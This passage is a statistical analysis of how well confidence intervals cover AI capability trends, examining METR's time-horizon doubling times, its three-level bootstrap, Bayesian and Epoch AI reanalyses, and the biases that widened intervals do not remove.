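Two studies from 2026 test intervals for the scores of AI models. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) used real results from 19 models on each of 24 medical-imaging tasks. Half the tasks were segmentation (outlining an organ or tumor) and half were classification. None of the standard distributions they tried fit the data well enough, so for each model and task they fitted a smooth distribution to the results, treated it as the true distribution and drew up to 10,000 samples from it.

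At n = 10 test images, the t interval for the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines had 92.5% coverage, and the bootstrap intervals had 88% to 89%. By n = 50, BCa was as reliable as the t interval, and the percentile interval was close behind. For accuracy (the share of images a model classifies correctly), the Wilson interval had close to 95% coverage at n = 10, compared with 91% for the percentile interval and 88% for BCa. These figures are medians over many models and tasks.

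The results for average overlap are consistent with Hesterberg's. He calculated that the percentile interval has 90% coverage for samples of ten normally distributed values, for which the t interval has exactly 95% coverage. Real scores are skewed, which seems to lower coverage by another one or two percentage points for the percentile interval and by two or three for the t interval.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* considers models that sort texts into categories. One of its metrics is F1, which combines the share of relevant texts that a model finds with the share of its selections that are relevant. When a tenth of the texts were relevant and the sample had 30 to 100 texts, the percentile interval for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage. F1 depends mostly on the relevant texts, and even a sample of 100 contains only about ten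 of them.

Both studies concern a score over many test items, so n is the number of items, and a developer can increase it by writing more. In a trend fit, more test items make each model's score more precise but do not add points to the line. In the running example, the scatter about the line is 0.84 doublings. Suppose that measurement error accounts for 0.4 of this, in the sense that

0.84² = 0.74² + 0.4²,

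where 0.74 is the scatter of the models' true values. Doubling the number of independent test items would reduce the measurement error to 0.28 and the total scatter to 0.79, only 6% less. The fit would still have ten degrees of freedom, so the percentile interval would become a little shorter but would still have 89.6% coverage.

The closest parallel to a trend in these studies is a simulation of texts from a small number of people. A model may find some people's writing easier to classify than others', so texts by the same person are not independent. With 30 texts per person and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same person, the variance of the average is

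1 + 0.1 × (30 − 1) = 3.9

times what it would be for independent texts. The 600 texts from 20 people then carry as much information as about 154 independent ones.

With 20 people, an interval based on the reduced sample size had only 93.0% coverage. Coverage rose to 94.7% when the interval also used a t quantile with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled people and kept all their texts had coverage under 90% when there were fewer than 20 people. The number of people limited the accuracy of the intervals, just as the number of AI models does in a trend fit.

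### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns BCa. André and colleagues found that BCa had better coverage than the percentile interval for means of skewed metrics in small samples, but worse coverage for accuracy at n = 10. In the text-classification study, BCa improved on the percentile interval for proportions, though problems remained when the sample was small and the success rate high. With ten test items, the observed success rate can take only eleven values, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on which true rates a study includes.

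BCa intervals for medians had very poor coverage, and it fell as the sample grew. Leaving out one observation at a time gives at most three different medians, too few to estimate the acceleration. In a trend fit, each omission usually gives a different slope, so BCa intervals for slopes should not have this problem.

Skewness explains a large part of the remaining variation. In André and colleagues' segmentation results, it accounted for about 48% of the variance in how quickly coverage approached 95%. To reach 92.5% coverage for a typical model, the percentile interval needed about 25 images for average overlap and about 75 for a measure of the distance between outlines, which is more skewed. Methods that correct for skewness, such as the studentized interval, therefore tend to do better in studies of skewed data. BCa and the percentile interval differ little when estimates are nearly symmetric,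 as in the food-price regressions.

Coverage error also depends on the target level. At n = 12 with normal errors, a 95% percentile interval for a slope misses the true value 10.4% of the time, about twice as often as it should. A 90% interval misses 16.4% of the time, which is only 1.6 times the correct rate, although the gap is larger in percentage points (6.4 compared with 5.4). Results from studies of 90% intervals, such as McCarthy and colleagues', are therefore not directly comparable with results for 95% intervals.

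Studies that count only total misses may also rank methods differently from those that count misses at each end separately. In one of Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's examples, a one-sided 95% limit for a standard deviation at n = 32, the double bootstrap had 93.7% coverage and the studentized method 86.3%, but the studentized limits were closer to the exact ones on average. A method can have poor coverage even when its limits are nearly right, if they are slightly too low most of the time.

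These simulations also fix the data set before the analysis begins. In practice, researchers often look at a plot and start the trend where the points seem to turn upwards. Percival and Rothrock (2003) showed that a standard test for a trend can then have an error rate up to ten times the nominal 5%. The bootstrap does not correct for this unless each resample repeats the choice of starting date.

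## What published intervals for AI capability trends cover

METR publishes bootstrap intervals for its doubling times, which it computes by resampling the test tasks while keeping the AI models fixed. These intervals show how much the doubling time would change with a new set of tasks. They leave out the scatter of the AI models around the trend line, which residual and pairs resampling measure.

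### METR's three-level bootstrap

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, revised METR's original paper and set out the procedure. They tested 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, with about eight runs for each pair of model and task. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each AI model, fit a curve that predicts the probability of success, p, from a task's human completion time, t:

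 p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The time horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and the constant β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The slope of a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gives the doubling time. Each bootstrap resample draws task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and the horizons and doubling time are recalculated from it. The interval is the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 resamples.

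The result is a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

The three levels matter because similar tasks, and repeated runs of one task, tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard curves would predict if runs were independent. Eight runs of one task therefore carry much less information than eight separate tasks, and a bootstrap that treated all runs as independent would give intervals that are too narrow.

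Every resample contains each of the twelve AI models exactly once, so with the same task noise, the interval would be about as long whether the twelve horizons lay almost exactly on a line or scattered widely around it.

Kwa and colleagues resampled AI models in a separate sensitivity check. They measured how far the date when horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours) moved when they resampled the tasks, runs or models, added noise to the human times, or changed the analysis. The check gives a spread of dates for each source of uncertainty, but the interval of 166 to 240 days does not include the spread from resampling models. Resampling models is also a form of pairs resampling, which often omits the isolated early models.

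### Why the slope is more reliable than a single horizon

According to METR, the error bars for a single horizon have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more, because the errors of different models are highly correlated. If METR happens to draw easy tasks, all the horizons come out too long. An equal error u in every logarithm does not affect the slope, since

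Σ(xᵢ − x̄)u / Sxx = 0.

The cancellation is incomplete, however. An interval extending a factor of two each way around a horizon corresponds to a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. If errors of this size were independent, the slope across eleven models released between March 2023 and November 2025 would have a standard error of about 0.2 doublings a year. METR's interval for the doubling time over this period, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to slopes of 2.27 to 3.41 doublings a year, or a standard error of about 0.29. The correlation therefore seems to make the slope less precise than it would be with independent errors.

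A likely reason is that short tasks largely determine the horizons of older models, while long tasks determine those of newer ones. An easy draw of long tasks raises only the newer horizons and steepens the trend line. Models released close together share most of their error and models released years apart share less, so the errors behave like the persistent errors described earlier. Resampling tasks is the right way to measure this, provided every model gets the same draw. In a March 2026 research note, METR describes running the bootstrap for individual horizons separately for each model. The length of the trend interval suggests that METR uses the same draw for every model when estimating the trend, because separate draws would make the errors independent and the interval about a third shorter.

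The slope is still estimated far more precisely than any single horizon, mainly because the horizons span a wide range. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and o3's of 110 minutes are 11.7 doublings apart, so an error of one doubling at either end is relatively small. METR says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. With dates like those in the twelve-date example, 0.5 seconds would give a doubling time of 185 days and 3 seconds would give 214. Both are close to seven months, but the difference is nearly 40% of the length of METR's interval.

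### Intervals that are longer on the short side

Intervals for a doubling time are normally longer on the upper side, but METR's interval of 166 to 240 days extends 41 days below the estimate and 33 days above it. The table compares this interval with those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which also lists results for the old task suite. The last column divides the slope interval's length above the estimate by its length below the estimate.

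| Fit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Days below and above | Ratio for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised paper, since 2019 | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 41 and 33 | 1.8 |
| Old suite, since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 34 and 27 | 1.7 |
| Old suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 36 and 46 | 1.3 |
| New suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 24 and 30 | 1.2 |

Both fits that start in 2019 have the unusual shape and neither fit that starts in 2023 does, which suggests that the earliest models cause it. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is close to the bottom of the suite, whose shortest tasks take a human about one second. If a resample contains few tasks that GPT-2 can do, its estimated horizon can drop far below one second, because there are no shorter tasks to limit the drop. Longer tasks, which GPT-2 fails, keep the horizon from rising as far. GPT-2 also has high leverage,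 so a very low horizon makes the line steeper. METR's range of 0.5 to 3 seconds is similarly lopsided, extending two doublings below the estimate and only 0.6 above. The ends of that range give doubling times 22 days below and 7 days above 207 days.

The newest models could have a similar effect at the other end, because overestimating the last horizon also steepens the line. On the old suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes around an estimate of 289, which is 1.4 doublings down and 2.1 up. But this cannot explain the shape in the revised paper, whose data ended with o3. The old suite's interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes around an estimate of 94, which is slightly further down than up in doublings.

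A third possibility is that the resampled slopes are centered above the original estimate, in which case a BCa interval would move towards slower growth. The endpoints alone do not show whether the bootstrap distribution is skewed or shifted, but the share of resampled slopes below the estimate would show this.

### Adding the scatter of the AI models

The scatter can be estimated from published figures, without the original data. Kwa and colleagues report that R², the share of the variance in the log horizons that the line explains, is at least 0.96. Let Syy be the sum of squared deviations of the log horizons from their average. In a straight-line fit,

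b̂²·Sxx = R²·Syy and Σeᵢ² = (1 − R²)·Syy.

The squared standard error of the slope is Σeᵢ²/[(n − 2)Sxx]. Dividing by b̂² and taking the square root gives

relative standard error = √( (1 − R²) / (R²(n − 2)) ).

With R² = 0.96 and n = 12, the slope's relative standard error is √(0.04/9.6), or 6.5%. The t interval for the slope extends 2.228 × 6.5% = 14.4% on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the doubling time runs from 207/1.144 to 207/0.856, or 181 to 242 days. A percentile interval from residual resampling would be about 186 to 234 days, because it extends only 1.79 standard errors on either side at this sample size. If R² were 0.98, the t interval would shrink to 188 to 230 days.

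These intervals look much like METR's 166 to 240 days, but they measure something else. Suppose that the estimated log horizon of model i is

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + dᵢ + uᵢ,

where dᵢ is the departure of the model's true horizon from the trend and uᵢ is the error from the particular tasks. Resampling tasks varies only uᵢ. The residuals contain dᵢ and most of uᵢ, but a task error that grows steadily with time tilts the fitted line and leaves no residual. The scatter therefore does not show this tilt, and the task bootstrap does not show dᵢ. Both include the task errors that are specific to one model, so adding the two variances would count those errors twice.

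Adding them anyway gives an upper limit, if the departures and the task errors are independent. METR's long-run interval corresponds to a relative standard error of about 9.8% for the slope. With no overlap, the total would be

√(9.8² + 6.5²) ≈ 12%.

METR's interval would then be too short by a factor of 1.2 and have about 90% coverage of the underlying growth rate. If all the scatter were task noise that the bootstrap already includes, coverage would be about 95%. The omission therefore has a modest effect for the long trend, assuming that the trend is straight and the models' departures from it are independent.

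The scatter of models around the trend could matter more for the fit since 2023. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time implies a relative standard error of 10.5% from the tasks. With 11 models and an R² of 0.90, the scatter would contribute a relative standard error of 11.1%, and coverage could be as low as 82%. With an R² of 0.96, coverage would be at least 90%.

The trend over the shortest period is the most uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but its table gives no interval. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their fit to 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. The next table shows the t interval from scatter alone for an 89-day estimate, with seven models and with nine. Nine is included because the new suite's 11 record-setting models probably include two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, which would leave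 nine since 2024.

| R² | Seven models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 56 to 208 days | 61 to 160 days |
| 0.90 | 64 to 144 days | 68 to 126 days |
| 0.96 | 72 to 116 days | 75 to 108 days |

The middle row is the most plausible, because it is close to what the long trend's scatter would produce. In the long trend, an R² of 0.96 with dates like those in the twelve-date example implies a scatter of about 0.74 doublings. The same scatter since 2024 would give an R² of about 0.88 for seven models over 14 months and 0.92 for nine models over 20 months. With seven models and an R² of 0.90, the data would be compatible with a doubling time as short as two months or as long as five. This range doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

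### A test with new tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 provided a test of METR's earlier intervals. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. The estimated slope rose by 0.58 doublings a year, about twice the old fit's bootstrap standard error.

That is a large change for a suite that kept most of its tasks. METR notes that its intervals describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new suites overlap substantially. A partial replacement should have moved the estimate less. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. A bootstrap cannot account for this, because it draws only from the tasks already in the suite. METR also re-estimated fewer models and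 changed its testing software, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the new tasks.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new suite lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised those of several recent models. This made the trend less straight but left its average slope unchanged, so a stable doubling time does not necessarily mean that the trend is straight. In the revised paper, o3 already lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

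In March 2026, METR also corrected an error by removing a penalty that had made its curve fits too shallow. This lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. If the reduction grew steadily from zero in March 2023 to 20% in November 2025, the doubling time would rise from 131 to about 137 days, which is well inside the interval.

### A Bayesian interval for the same data

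Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates task difficulty, the AI models' ability and the trend in one Bayesian model instead of in separate stages. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Assuming exponential growth, it estimates a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), with a 95% credible interval of 113 to 155 days.

Moss's interval, computed without resampling, contains 95% of the probability that the model assigns to the doubling time, given the data and the prior assumptions. It is not guaranteed to contain the true doubling time in 95% of repeated samples. It is about a fifth narrower than METR's, and Moss warns that it is too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as known.

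The choice of curve matters more for long forecasts. Moss found that four shapes fitted the data about equally well. A straight line on the log scale reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, with an interval from June 2031 to October 2033. A quadratic curve reaches it in December 2029, before the straight line's interval begins. An interval for a doubling time is calculated assuming exponential growth, so it cannot include uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

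Nguyen and Fithian show that estimates of individual models' horizons also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI models rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed the most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap refits the same type of curve to every resample, so its intervals don't include uncertainty about the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

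### Other capability trends

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this scale to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted a line to the models that set a record at release. The slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

They also re-estimated everything 100 times, dropping a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The middle 95% of the slopes ran from 0.43 to 0.64. This check resembles METR's task resampling, but the range depends on how many benchmarks each repetition drops, so it has no definite nominal coverage.

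Ho and colleagues found that one unit on their scale multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. A slope of 0.55 corresponds to a doubling time of 125 days, and inverting the slope's interval gives 102 to 152 days. This doubling time is close to METR's result since 2023, but it is not independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues calibrated the conversion on METR's horizons. The interval also doesn't include the error in the estimate of 3.69. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses METR's published horizons as one of its four measures of progress.

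Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025, its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard reported growth of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. A normal approximation would give a 95% interval of about 12.5 to 18.5. The relative standard error is about 10%, similar to that of METR's trend. Epoch AI reports growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The scores of the first four record-setting models in that period span only ten points, and the 90% interval for each score is three to five points wide.

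Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less precise. Ho and colleagues measured how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. They used

annual efficiency gain = exp(Δb/k),

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability at constant computing power and k is the gain in capability per unit of log computing power. They estimated k separately from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

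| Family used for k | k | Δb and 95% interval | Efficiency gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 times (7 to 50) |

Each interval is calculated from the standard error and t statistic of a trend in algorithmic quality, without resampling. It treats k as known, although a line through four points has only two degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 4.3. Fieller's method would suit the gain better, because the gain depends on the ratio of two estimates. The differences between the three rows show some of the uncertainty that the individual intervals omit, and Ho and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to k. Their central estimate is a gain of about six times a year, within an overall range of 1 to 50.

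Two older studies had similarly wide intervals. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a halving time of 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14, from more than 200 evaluations. Both intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, as expected when a halving time is calculated from the reciprocal of a slope. The language study had far more data than METR's trend, but computing power and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

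Trends in training compute have changed too. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and one of 6 to 10 months from later work. The studies cover different periods and select systems differently, so the difference need not be a statistical error. Still, a reader who extrapolated the first trend could not have relied on its confidence interval to cover the later one.

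The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been 8 months. The estimated slope therefore rose from 1.5 to about 2.6 doublings a year within three months. If the first estimate had a relative standard error of 10%, this would be a change of seven standard errors, so either that estimate was much less certain or the trend itself changed. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above even the faster trend.

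Lyptus Research also studied cybersecurity, using METR's method and ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. As with METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days, the choice of starting date changes the estimate by more than a typical 95% interval would cover.

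### A simulation of false alarms

Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to a test of coverage. To measure how quickly their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, they generated artificial models and benchmarks with a known trend. In one typical setup, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The method fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models, estimating the date of the break from the data. It reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a certain factor.

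With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when all models accelerated. But when the true slope never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

The same method applied to real data put a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 before and 0.689 after, a ratio just below the threshold of 2 (1.95). Because the simulation produced so many false alarms, this result alone is weak evidence of an acceleration. The simulation measured false alarms, not interval coverage, but it shows how unreliable a recent slope becomes when the analyst also searches for its starting date. A direct test of METR's interval would have to simulate both new tasks and new AI models around a known trend line.

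### Limits that a wider interval does not remove

METR and Epoch AI fit their main trends to models that set a record when they appeared. This selection favors models whose scores happened to be too high. The higher score of two equally good models exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement error on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. If this bias stays constant, it raises the whole line and leaves the slope unchanged. But if the number of close competitors grew from two to ten between 2023 and late 2025, and the error specific to each model was 0.3 doublings, the slope would be too high by about 0.11 doublings a year, or 4% of METR's estimate of the slope since 2023.

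Selecting records also tends to raise R², because each record must exceed the previous one and so the horizons always rise. The formula above then gives too small a standard error, and METR's task bootstrap does not correct this. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 critique, notes that METR also selects which models to add, mostly choosing those it expects to push the frontier.

Models with shared lineage provide less independent information. Developers build new models on earlier ones, and competitors adopt similar training methods, so neighboring models may lie on the same side of the trend. As described earlier, even a weak correlation of this kind lowers coverage noticeably. Kwa and colleagues found that models also share strengths on particular tasks. Success rates on individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, even after they adjusted for task length and each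 model's overall ability.

The task suite's ceiling affects the newest models most. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. If the true times were shorter than estimated, enough to halve the newest horizons but leave those from 2023 unchanged, the doubling time would be about 151 days instead of 131.

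In METR's research note, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of just under 12 hours. Without the public tasks, the estimate fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few long research tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human times reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The same noise made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. The noise therefore makes the end of the trend steeper, and the bootstrap does not account for it because each task's length stays the same in every resample.

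METR argues that the task distribution is still the largest source of uncertainty and that most reasonable changes to the analysis leave the horizons inside their intervals. This is reassuring for a single horizon, whose interval is very wide, but less so for the slope, because errors that are small for one model can add up if they all shift recent models' horizons in the same direction.

METR has also almost run out of tasks that can extend the series. Its longest task takes a human about 30 hours. The last update listed on METR's results page, from May 8, 2026, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about horizons above 16 hours. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described the plot as having ended with Claude Mythos.
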